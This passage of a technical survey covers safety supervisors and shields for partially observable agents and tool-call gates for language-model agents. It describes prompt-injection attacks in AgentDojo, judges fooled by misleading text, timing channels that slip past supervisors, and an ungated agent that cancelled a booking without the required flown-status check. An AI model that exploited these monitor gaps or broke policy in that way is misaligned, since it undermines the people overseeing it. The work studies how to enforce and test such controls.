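Chakraborty and colleagues set N to the number of hidden states, |S|, which is too small in general. A ten-state problem shows this. The first action takes the agent from the start state to one of four states, each representing a binary digit with value 0, and the agent cannot tell which one it is in. Together, the states it could be in represent the binary number 0000.

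Each later action adds 1 by changing one digit from 0 to 1 and all lower digits from 1 to 0. It leads to the bad state if the agent's digit differs from the value the action requires. The agent therefore has exactly one safe action at each step until the number reaches 1111, and then it has none. It can avoid all risk for 16 steps, but not for 17. The proof, however, assumes a risk within ten steps, since |S| = 10. Setting N = 2^|S|, the number of sets of hidden states, corrects the argument, and the theorem still holds.

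The theorem also means that a program can find a policy that exceeds the threshold whenever one exists, by listing all finite-state controllers in order of size and checking each one exactly. If no policy exceeds the threshold, the search never ends, and no algorithm can always recognise this case because the problem is undecidable.

### Rules with counters

A designer who needs more memory can give the supervisor counters and variables instead of a fixed set of states. Ray's gates have both, so they can, for instance, cap how much an assistant may transfer to each recipient by storing a running total for everyone who has received money.

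A finite automaton could track each recipient's total only for a known list of recipients. With a cap of 100 per recipient and whole-number amounts, each total has 101 permitted values, so five recipients already require 101⁵ states, more than 10 billion.

The gate can run such a rule easily by updating the relevant counter and comparing it with the cap. Analysing the rule in advance can be much harder. For example, a designer might want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since rules that never do are probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules with two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

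This is because two such counters and a finite list of instructions can simulate any computer program. Ray turns the program into a rule that carries out one instruction each time the agent takes the action "tick", and the rule is violated if the program reaches its final instruction. The rule can therefore block an action exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

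The question becomes decidable, and in fact solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, if:

- counters only go up;
- rules compare them only with constants, never with each other;
- each recipient's counters are independent of everyone else's.

The spending cap meets these conditions, and two simplifications make it easy to analyse. First, all totals above 100 have the same effect, so the analysis can treat them as 101, leaving 102 values (0 to 101). Second, transfers to one recipient do not affect the totals of others, so if a sequence of transfers exceeds the cap for one person, the transfers to that person alone also exceed it. The analysis therefore needs only one recipient, however many the assistant pays.

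The lead rule for the tiger does not meet the conditions. It could count hear-left and hear-right observations with two counters that only go up, but it would have to compare them. Ray points out that such comparisons make these counters as powerful as ones that can also go down. However, the lead rule needs only one counter that goes up and down, and rules with a single such counter can still be analysed because they are a special case of pushdown automata.

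Basin and colleagues find a similar boundary when they ask whether a monitor can enforce a given policy. This question is PSPACE-complete for regular languages but undecidable for context-free languages, a larger class that includes the lead rule.

### Situations that look the same

More memory does not help a supervisor distinguish two situations with the same history. It has to allow the same actions in both.

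Suppose a delivery robot's sensor reports "clear" both when the road is empty and when a parked van hides an approaching car, and two per cent of these reports are of the second kind. If the supervisor lets the robot cross after "clear", it accepts that risk. If it forbids crossing, it also prevents the 98 per cent of crossings that would have been harmless. The supervisor can do better only if the robot has an action that reveals the difference, such as edging forward to see past the van, which it can require before crossing. If no action produces different observations in the two situations, no supervisor can treat them differently.

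The automaton also cannot enforce requirements on the planner's intentions. In the tiger problem, a careful planner and a hostile one may both listen twice and hear the tiger on the left both times. They then have the same history and get the same permissions, even if the hostile planner would open the left-hand door given the chance. A supervisor can protect against the hostile planner only by limiting what every planner may do after that history.

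### Requirements that compare several runs

Some requirements concern what an agent would have done in other runs. Schneider gives the example of information-flow policies, which restrict what an outsider can learn from a system's behaviour.

Suppose an agent reads a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then presses button A or B in view of an outsider. The outsider learns the bit if the agent presses A for 0 and B for 1, but learns nothing if the agent always presses the same button. A supervisor that allows both harmless planners, always A and always B, also allows the leak through history mixing, because the agent can follow one planner after reading 0 and the other after reading 1. To prevent the leak, the supervisor has to forbid one of the buttons altogether, which is stricter than the requirement. Schneider notes that all monitors that prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy in this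 way.

Forbidding actions can even create a leak. An agent that picks a button by tossing a fair coin reveals nothing about the secret. But if the supervisor forbids A when the secret is 1, perhaps for an unrelated reason, then pressing A reveals that the secret is 0. Safety properties don't have this problem, because forbidding actions cannot make an agent that satisfies a safety property violate it.

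A probability limit also applies to a whole set of runs, so the designer has to choose the allowed strings in advance to keep the total risk within the limit.

### Actions that the alphabet does not record

A supervisor can enforce a rule only if its letters distinguish what the rule forbids from what it allows. Schneider's automaton for "no sending after reading a file" works only if the letter for sending covers every way of getting a message out. If the agent can copy the file to a shared folder and the automaton treats this as ordinary saving, the automaton won't stop the agent from passing on the contents. Schneider warns that some ways of sending may be buried deep in the system and that the designer has to find them all.

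Letters can also be too coarse. If "send an email" is a single action, the supervisor must allow every email or forbid them all. The designer can split the action by recipient, but 20 recipients require 20 letters for each observation, and the text of the email is still unrestricted. Ray's gates can also use yes-or-no facts about an action, such as whether an email contains personal data. The theorem assumes these facts are correct.

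The supervisor also cannot restrict the agent's timing if the model does not record how long the agent waits before acting. The agent can then signal to an outsider by waiting one second to send a 0 and two seconds to send a 1, even if the supervisor dictates every action.

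## What happens when the model or the sensor is wrong

Every probability guarantee so far depends on the transition and observation probabilities in the model. If they are wrong, the real risk may exceed the limit.

### How much error the tiger supervisors tolerate

The two-report supervisor with the hear-left permission also lets the agent open the right-hand door after a single hear-left. If each report has error rate e, runs that begin with hear-left add at most e/2 to the risk and the other runs add at most e²/2, so the worst-case risk is e/2 + e²/2. Without the permission, the worst-case risk is e².

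| Error rate of a report | Risk with the hear-left permission | Risk of the two-report supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.086 | 0.023 |
| 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.063 |

The supervisor with the permission meets the limit of 0.1 only if reports are right at least about 82.9 per cent of the time, roughly two points below the assumed 85 per cent. The two-report supervisor still meets the limit when reports are right only 68.4 per cent of the time. The permission used up most of the allowed risk, which left little margin for a worse sensor.

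Wrong starting probabilities can also break the limit. If the tiger is on the right in more than about 61 per cent of runs, the supervisor with the permission breaks it even if the sensor works exactly as modelled. The two-report supervisor's worst case does not depend on how often the tiger is on each side.

The two-report supervisor's worst-case risk is 0.0225 only if the reports are independent. Suppose an echo in the room misleads the agent, and the second report always repeats the first. The worst-case risk then rises to 0.15. Testing reports one by one would not reveal the problem, because each report is still right 85 per cent of the time.

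### Finding the tolerance of a controller

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, calculate how much sensor error a given finite-state controller can tolerate. They look for the largest δ such that the controller's expected reward stays above a threshold even if every observation probability differs from the model by up to δ. Increasing δ only adds models to consider, so the worst-case expected reward never improves, and a program can find the largest acceptable δ by bisection.

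For each δ, the program has to find the worst sensor. If the errors may vary with the history, finding it takes polynomial time, because it is enough to consider errors that vary with the controller's current node. If the sensor has one fixed set of wrong probabilities, no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The tolerance for history-dependent errors is never larger than the tolerance for fixed ones, so a designer can safely use the history-dependent tolerance in both cases.

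In the original tiger problem with rewards, a deviation of 0.0031 reduces a near-optimal policy's expected reward by 5 per cent. A deviation of 0.0469, which lowers the reliability of the reports from 85 to about 80 per cent, reduces it by 85 per cent. Other problems are far less sensitive. In one where a rover inspects and collects rocks, even completely wrong observation probabilities reduce the expected reward by at most 35 per cent.

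A controller that measures more often can tolerate a worse sensor. Kraske and colleagues compare two methods of inspecting manufactured parts. The first uses a machine that is 99 per cent accurate, and the second takes more measurements with a machine that is 90.2 per cent accurate. At those accuracies, both methods accept about one in 100 faulty parts, but the second tolerates a much larger loss of accuracy.

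### Wrong numbers and missing possibilities

Kraske and colleagues assume that any observation the model rules out remains impossible. Zero-risk supervisors need the same assumption, but they are unaffected by errors that change only the values of nonzero probabilities. Carr and colleagues explain that these supervisors use only the graph of the POMDP, meaning which transitions and observations are possible.

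An error in the graph can break the supervisor's zero-risk guarantee. If the model treats the tiger reports as always right, the supervisor allows the agent to open a door after one report. If one report in 1,000 is wrong, the worst-case risk is 0.001 instead of zero. An agent that listens again after a wrong report will probably hear the tiger on the other side. The model rules out conflicting reports, so the automaton then rejects every action and the agent is stuck. A designer could use this as an alarm, but it can't help an agent that has already opened a door after the first report.

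A designer who is unsure whether an observation is possible should assume it is. This can make a supervisor that only avoids bad states too strict, but not unsafe. Carr and colleagues likewise use a model whose graph may contain more than the real system's in their work on local shields.

### Interval shielding

A designer can instead replace each probability with a range. Suppose 15 of 100 test reports were wrong. The 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, puts the error rate between about 8.7 and 23.5 per cent. At the upper end, the supervisor with the hear-left permission has a risk of 0.145. If 300 of 2,000 reports were wrong, the upper end is about 16.7 per cent and the risk is 0.097, so the supervisor meets the limit for every error rate in the range.

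Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use such ranges while the agent is running. Their typical sensor is a neural network that classifies camera images. The method has four steps:

1. From labelled examples, calculate a range for the probability of each observation in each state.
2. Compute a basic shield as if the agent could see the state. In each state, it allows the actions that keep the agent in a safe set C with probability at least γ.
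3. During the run, track every belief that fits the history and the ranges.
4. Allow an action only if, under each of these beliefs, the basic shield would allow it with probability at least β.

Suppose the tiger reports are right between 80 and 90 per cent of the time, and β is 0.85. After one hear-left, the belief in tiger-left lies between 0.8 and 0.9. A shield using the single estimate of 0.85 would let the agent open the right-hand door, but the interval shield does not, because 0.8 is below β. After a second hear-left, the lowest possible belief is 0.941, so the interval shield lets the agent open the door.

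After one report for each side, the belief in tiger-left lies between 0.31 and 0.69. A sensor whose probabilities stay fixed could produce only beliefs between 0.36 and 0.64. The range is wider because Scarbro and Mangal let the probabilities change within their ranges at every step, which protects against a varying sensor and makes the bounds easier to compute.

The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to track, because each observation multiplies the number of extreme cases. The shield therefore stores only a lower and an upper bound for the probability of each state, and updates them by linear programming. The resulting set, called an envelope, contains every belief that fits the history and some that don't. The extra beliefs can cause the shield to block a safe action, but never to allow an unsafe one. In a test, the envelope's worst-case safety score for an action was on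 average about 0.05 lower than the score from sampled beliefs.

### What the interval guarantee covers

The guarantee depends on all the true observation probabilities lying in their ranges, which happens with probability at least λ over the labelled data. If they do, an agent that starts in C and takes only allowed actions stays in C for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H.

This bound falls quickly. With γ = 1, it is 0.358 after 20 steps if β = 0.95, and 0.122 if β = 0.90.

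The proof also needs a condition that the theorem does not state, for example that an agent cannot return to C after leaving it. Otherwise, runs in which the agent has already left C may help an action pass the test. Suppose β = 0.9, γ = 1, and the first action leads out of C with probability 0.1. If the basic shield allows a second action in all the runs that have left C and in eight ninths of the others, that action scores exactly 0.9 and passes. But the agent may then stay in C throughout with a probability of only 0.8, below the promised 0.81.

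The method assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly. It tolerates a change in the agent's behaviour, which alters how often the agent visits each state but not how the sensor responds there. However, fog that was absent from the labelled images can push the sensor's probabilities outside the ranges estimated from those images. Collecting more data in clear weather makes this more likely because it narrows the ranges.

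The ranges do allow for some outcomes that never appeared in the data. If the network never produced a certain label in 100 examples of a state, the 95 per cent range for that label still reaches 3.6 per cent, whereas a support-based shield built from the observed frequencies would treat the label as impossible.

### Interval shields in tests

Scarbro and Mangal tested four tasks: keeping an aircraft on the centre line while taxiing, avoiding obstacles on a grid, balancing a pole on a cart, and crossing a grid without running out of fuel. A run could fail, get stuck because the shield blocked every action, or finish safely. The table gives the percentage of each outcome over 200 runs, at the threshold where each shield had the fewest failures. The simulation drew the sensor's true probabilities at random from the ranges.

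| Task | States / observations | Zero-risk shield | Single estimate | Interval shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxiing | 16 / 16 | 9 / 91 / 0 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 |
| obstacles | 50 / 3 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 |
| pole | 82 / 82 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | too slow |
| fuel | 344 / 29 | too large | 0 / 84 / 16 | too slow |

In the taxiing task, the zero-risk shield could not rule out failure from any set of possible states, so it blocked nearly everything. The interval shield led to fewer failures than the single estimate, but on the obstacle grid it also left four in five runs stuck. In the pole task, one observation almost identifies the state, so all the shields that could run did equally well.

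The interval shield's advantage over a single estimate is less clear when completed runs also count. With the threshold that gave the most safe runs, the single estimate completed 63 per cent of the taxiing runs and the interval shield 53 per cent. In a further taxiing test, with a sensor optimised to cause failures, the single estimate's lowest failure rate was 29.5 per cent, with 0.5 per cent of runs getting stuck. The interval shield's lowest failure rate was 27 per cent, with 19.5 per cent getting stuck. The interval shield also took 83 milliseconds per decision in the taxiing task, while the single estimate took about 9 microseconds.

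### Conformal shielding

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that needs no model of the sensor. The neural network outputs a set of states instead of a single best guess, and conformal prediction determines how large the set must be. The designer runs the network on calibration images whose true states are known and finds a cut-off at which the sets include the true state often enough, say in 95 per cent of cases. The set for a new image then contains the true state with at least that probability, provided the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

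The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. An action is acceptable in a state if, after taking it, the agent could use perfect perception to keep the probability of failing within a few steps below a chosen threshold.

This shield depends only on the latest set, so it corresponds to a supervisor automaton with a single accepting state whose observations are the predicted sets. No setting of such a supervisor works well in the tiger problem. If the set must contain the tiger's true side 95 per cent of the time, one report that is 85 per cent reliable cannot exclude either side, so the agent can only listen, however many reports agree. If 80 per cent is enough, the set contains only the reported side, and the agent may open a door after one report, with a worst-case risk of 0.15.

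The paper's introduction describes the shield as locally safe, but its theory section leaves the proof to future work. The proof is difficult because the calibration images come from an unshielded agent that acts at random, while a shielded agent visits different states. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but they have not shown that this leads to a guarantee.

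If perception is perfect, each allowed action has a risk of at most r, and the agent never gets stuck, then the agent provably fails within n steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is about 0.96.

A guarantee for each image also weakens over a run. With 95 per cent coverage, the set may miss the true state about once in 20 steps on average. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) addresses this by treating the errors of a whole run as one calibration example. The estimation error then stays within a fixed radius at every sampling time with the chosen probability, even if errors within a run depend on each other. The designer needs calibration runs with known true states, and the runs must still be exchangeable. The probability is an average over runs, so it may be lower for runs that pass through a difficult state.

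### Safety bought with stuck runs

Scarbro and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated robot that follows the centre line of a taxiway. They used 15 per cent of their 5,500 images for calibration. The network had to recognise 15 states, combining five distances from the line with three headings. Raising the coverage from 95 to 99 or 99.5 per cent reduced failures but left the robot stuck much more often. The robot completed more runs at 95 per cent coverage than it did with a shield that treated the network's top prediction as correct, but fewer at the higher levels.

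Scarbro and Mangal later compared this shield with theirs, using the same network and 20-step runs:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| interval, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| single estimate, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The conformal shield either blocked most runs or let most of them fail, which is consistent with its lack of memory. The single estimate completed the most runs, though nearly half still failed. These figures are rough. The paper reports 200 runs for each row, but the error margins in the last two rows match 100 runs. The comparison also leaves out changes in the sensor between calibration and use, which are the main reason to use ranges.

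If a run gets stuck, the supervisor is blocking, and the designer has to decide what the agent does next. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another reading, halting or alerting a human operator, but they do not model these options, so their failure rates do not include the risk of these fallbacks.

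## Automata that gate the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to look up a reservation, send an email or run a shell command. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, a surrounding program runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as text. Tool results and users' messages are therefore the agent's observations, and tool calls are its actions. The hidden state is everything the agent has not read, such as the rest of an airline's database or the user's actual intent. A program between the model and its tools, usually called a gate or guardrail, can act as a supervisor by deciding from the history whether the next call may run.

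### What carries over

Suppose an agent may not make a payment until an identity check has succeeded. An automaton for this rule needs two accepting states, "unchecked" and "checked", and the sink. In "unchecked", any letter whose observation is "check passed" leads to "checked", even if its action is the payment, because the observation comes before the action. Any other letter with a payment leads to the sink, and the remaining letters keep the automaton in "unchecked". The rule is prefix-closed because a run can break it only by making a payment.

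A supervisor of a language-model agent can also prevent some events but not others. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), the software can block the agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes, but not tool outcomes, human decisions or incoming messages. The paper derives a maximally permissive supervisor that is safe and always leaves the agent a way to finish, where finishing includes stopping without acting and handing the task to a human. A maximally permissive supervisor exists here because the requirement is a set of forbidden situations, not a probability limit.

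The supervisor automaton gave the planner a list of allowed actions, but a language model can propose any tool call. Most gates return an error message if the call is forbidden. This message is a new observation that may affect the model's next proposal.

Gates also share a weakness of supervisors with goals, because they can prevent a wrong action but cannot force a right one. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes this limit in a gate that refuses bookings, where the remaining failures are omissions.

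### Unlimited data and unknown probabilities

The text of an email can take any value, so there is no finite alphabet of complete tool calls. Gates therefore store values alongside a finite state. For the rule "authenticate before access", Ray uses a flag for whether anyone has authenticated and a stored name, and the gate allows access only if the requester's name matches the stored one. *Sapien* (2026) compiles a policy into a nondeterministic automaton and pairs each active state with records of earlier calls, so two runs in the same state can have different permissions. For example, a policy could let an agent forward only the invoice its own search returned.

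The missing probabilities are a bigger loss. Nobody can write down how likely a customer is to lie or a web page is to be wrong, so the designer can't build a product to check or compute a worst-case risk to compare with a limit. Most gates therefore forbid certain strings outright, and the designer doesn't learn how often someone who passes the identity check is an impostor.

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) reduces each situation to a list of true-or-false facts, counts the transitions between these lists in recorded runs, and uses the counts to estimate the probability that the current run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor warns the agent or halts it. In tests with household agents, warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, while the agents completed 80 per cent as many tasks as before.

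But the resulting Markov chain describes how one agent behaves in one environment. It gives no bound on what other planners could do, and it may become inaccurate if the agent's behavior changes, including in response to the warnings. There may also be too little data for a formal guarantee. In driving tests, the chains came from 30 runs per scenario, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is well below the number needed.

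### Soteria: a plan that works as an automaton

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its plan as an automaton before it calls any tool. For each domain, a language model first turns the policy document and tool descriptions into logical rules, which people then check and correct. This took a few hours per domain. The airline domain has 24 rules, including one that requires the agent to confirm, before it cancels a reservation, that no flight in it has been flown.

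A plan has finitely many states. In each state the agent makes at most one tool call and stores the result in a variable, and conditions on the variables, called guards, select the next state. Plans may not contain loops. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks that:

- every call meets the tool's requirements on its inputs;
- some guard always holds, so the plan cannot get stuck;
- every path through the plan obeys the rules.

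The second check corresponds to the non-blocking condition. For the third, Dafny analyzes a log of the calls made along each path. In the paper's example, the model's first plan looks up the reservation, calculates the booking's age, and cancels if it is at most 24 hours. The log for the cancellation path contains a cancellation but no flown-status check, so Dafny reports an error and the model has to revise the plan.

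The corrected plan, leaving out some other grounds for cancelling, is:

| State | Available call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | look up the reservation | CHECK_FLOWN |
| CHECK_FLOWN | check that no flight has been flown | CHECK_AGE, if none has |
| CHECK_AGE | calculate the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if at most 24 hours, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
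| DO_CANCEL | cancel the reservation | DONE |

In Soteria's strict mode, the agent can make only the calls available in the current state. Suppose a user asks to cancel reservation RES123, booked 12 hours ago. The model looks it up and then tries to cancel it. The plan is in CHECK_FLOWN, where cancelling isn't available, so Soteria blocks the call and returns an error that lists the available actions. The model then runs the flown-status check, which succeeds, and calculates the booking's age. The guard selects DO_CANCEL, and Soteria allows the cancellation. Soteria silently drops any call the model makes after reaching DONE.

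This is close to a single-action supervisor, and it blocks harmless calls too. If the user also wants to see reservation RES456, the model cannot look it up while the plan is in DO_CANCEL.

The more permissive default mode shows the model the plan as a flowchart but lets it choose any call. A monitor blocks a call only if adding it to the log would break a rule. Because the monitor checks every call, the default mode can also use a partly verified plan, whereas strict mode runs only fully verified ones.

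Blocking alone cannot enforce liveness properties, such as the rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it, but plans can help. A verified plan includes the read on every path and has no loops, so the read comes within a bounded number of steps. In strict mode, the agent cannot reach the end of the plan without doing the read. In the default mode, Soteria checks for missing reads when the task ends.

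### How well Soteria worked

He and colleagues tested the default mode with four models on 207 tasks: airline and retail customer service from τ²-bench, and file and office work from Toolathlon. No run broke a rule, but this was largely guaranteed because the monitor blocks calls that break the same rules the experiment uses to count violations. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

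Task success is the more informative measure. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested:

| Benchmark | Completed, no gate | Completed with no violation, no gate | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On Toolathlon, Soteria increased the share of tasks completed within the rules but reduced the total number completed.

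Much of the retail gain probably came from guidance. Without a gate, Opus made the expected database change in 57 per cent of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it passed the customer to a human. When it had a plan that named the change, it made that change every time.

In a separate test on the airline tasks, with verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54 per cent of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash 62 per cent. With the monitor, they completed 60 and 62 per cent and no longer committed violations, so blocking did not lower either model's completion rate. Soteria's advantage over other monitors is less certain for weaker models. Over five airline runs with fewer planning attempts, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50.8 per cent with Soteria and 48.0 per cent with AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based monitor, and the confidence intervals overlap.

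The guarantee also doesn't rule out bad actions that the rules allow. In one ungated run, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it without checking whether any flight had been flown. The benchmark gave the run full credit. Soteria would block that cancellation until the agent ran the check. As printed, though, the eligibility rule requires only that some earlier lookup showed business class. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and passed the flown-status check could still cancel it.

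### What Tether and ActGov remember

Soteria's strict mode remembers a position in a plan and some variables. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, gate agents that run shell commands, where the danger often lies in where data has travelled. The text of a command may not reveal everything it will do, so Tether runs it in a temporary layer over the file system, infers its effects from its system calls, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. Between commands, Tether stores:

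- a sensitivity label for each file or other resource;
- a label for the information the agent has read so far;
- the agent's privilege level, user or administrator.

Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. Copying does not raise the label on the agent's own information, since the agent never sees the inventory's contents. Reading the inventory would raise that label, and anything the agent wrote afterwards would inherit it.

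On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3 and 5.0 per cent of harmless runs. That scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule and activity that Tether cannot trace in detail, such as background processes and database queries.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the history and the proposed call before each tool call, using a fixed set of records instead of labels on files. One record shows whether the agent is still waiting for a user's approval, and another shows where an argument came from. Each record has finitely many possible values, so a solver can check the policy against every combination before deployment. Some records come directly from structured data, but a language model has to fill in others. If the model wrongly attributes an attacker's account number to the user, ActGov may apply a correct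 policy to a false record. A supervisor with an imperfect sensor has the same problem.

### When blocking raises task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where a gate made an agent more useful as well as safer. They used the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, whose tools carry out any well-formed call even if the airline's policy forbids it. An agent that cancels a non-refundable booking gets no error, but the final database is wrong and the task counts as failed. For gpt-4o-mini, an inexpensive older model, 78 per cent of failures were silent in this way.

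They added four gates. Each is a short program that reads the database and the proposed call, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gates covered eligibility for cancellation, baggage allowances, changes to the number of passengers, and writing to records the agent had not yet read.

| Model | Trials per task | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
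| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The share of tasks that gpt-4o-mini solved in all five trials rose from 8 to 26 per cent. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. The result for gpt-5.2 is weaker evidence because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat it.

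Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. In an audit of five candidate gates, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all of them wrong. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, of which 40 were correct. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success, while removing any one of the others raised it.

The cancellation gate was especially useful against deception. In one task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate relied on the database instead of the user's story, so agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 trials, compared with at most one of 16 for agents without it. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found an acceptable alternative and failed all five trials.

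Gates had no such benefit where the tools already enforced the policy. On eight retail tasks of this kind, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent. The drop could be due to chance, and it came largely from a bug in one gate.

Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same set of tasks, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. They also did not test whether emphasizing the same rules more in the prompt would have helped as much. Part of the gain may come from the reasons the gates return, which show the agent what to fix.

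### Gates that rely on a fallible judge

A program can look up whether a ticket is refundable, but not whether an email reveals private information. For questions like the second, a gate can use another language model, called a judge, to score how likely a call is to violate a policy, and block the call if the score reaches a threshold. Ray's theorem about what gates can enforce assumes that such judgements are correct.

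Ray tested what happens when they are not, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some tool results contain planted instructions that try to divert the agent from its task. The agent was a small open model with 7 billion parameters. It ran 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates, which used judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
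|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped nearly all attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter gate's effect on attacks across all the tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Because the thresholds differ, the comparison does not show that the smaller judge is better.

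The stricter gate reduced the number of completed tasks by 70 overall. Of that reduction, 57 came from 560 episodes of office tasks, where the gate brought no benefit because no attack succeeded even without one. In those episodes it blocked 85 per cent of calls, and task success fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

A judge that does well in a static test can still be of little use in a running agent. On texts from the banking tasks, a judge with 9 billion parameters scored a planted instruction higher than a legitimate request about 92 per cent of the time. When the same judge gated tool calls at the threshold that blocked the most calls, successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while task success fell from 41 to 33 per cent. Some of this gap may arise because the judge scored instructions in the static test but tool calls in the agent. Ray also found that most judges missed more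 violations when misleading text was added to what they read.

### Why ungated logs do not predict gated behaviour

A designer might estimate a gate's effect from logs of an agent running without one, by marking the calls the gate would have blocked and counting the violations that remain. This works only if blocking a call would not change the agent's later calls, but a blocked agent may retry the call, reword it, use a different tool or give up. The ungated logs contain no refusals, so they provide no evidence of which it would do.

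Ray proves that no statistical method can get around this, using two systems in which the agent proposes two calls. In both, the first call is a violation with probability q, and the second is harmless if the first goes ahead. If the gate blocks the first call, the second is still harmless in system A but is a violation with probability p in system B. The judge gives every call the same score. Without a gate, both systems produce identical logs and scores.

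Let q be 0.1 and p be 0.5. Without a gate, the risk of a violation is 0.1 in both systems. A gate that blocks only the first call reduces the risk to 0 in system A but raises it to 0.5 in system B. To remove all risk in system B, the gate has to block both calls. It then blocks an expected 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 harmless calls, compared with 0.9 in system A. The designer cannot determine from ungated data, however much is collected, which system the gate will be used in.

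The AgentDojo agent may have behaved like system B at times. Ray reran the tasks in which attacks could succeed and compared the runs in 389 pairs, each with the same task and attack. For the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour, but they are weaker evidence than that because the agent's results also varied between runs. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in these tasks in the original experiment and 38 in the rerun. Comparing two ungated runs pair by pair would show how many of the 22 attacks that succeeded only with the lighter gate are ordinary variation.

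If the designer knows how the agent responds to being blocked, a gate can use that knowledge, and memory becomes valuable. Ray gives an invented example in which the agent's first call gets a high score with probability 0.4 and a low score otherwise. The call is a violation with probability 0.8 if its score is high and 0.2 if it is low. An allowed call ends the episode. After a blocked call, the agent makes one more proposal, which gets the same score whatever the first score was, but is a violation with probability 0.6 if the first score was high and 0.02 if it was low.

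With the risk capped at 0.05, the best gate blocks both calls after a high first score. After a low first score, it allows the first call with probability about 0.35, and otherwise blocks it and allows the second. On average, this gate blocks 0.551 harmless calls per episode. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number has to block 0.863, because it cannot distinguish the two kinds of second proposal.

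Rules that a gate can check exactly, such as "no payment before an identity check", hold however the agent reacts to a refusal, because they cover every call it might propose. The agent's reaction does affect whether it finishes its task, and designers have tried to influence that. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the model can correct a refused call using the gate's feedback, or the proof assistant Lean can repair the call and prove that the result is allowed.

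When a call is blocked, *MENTOR* (2026) can tell the agent which call it has to make first. It can also rule out pieces of text that would form an unsafe call as the model writes. The model can then choose only safe calls, much like a planner under a supervisor automaton.
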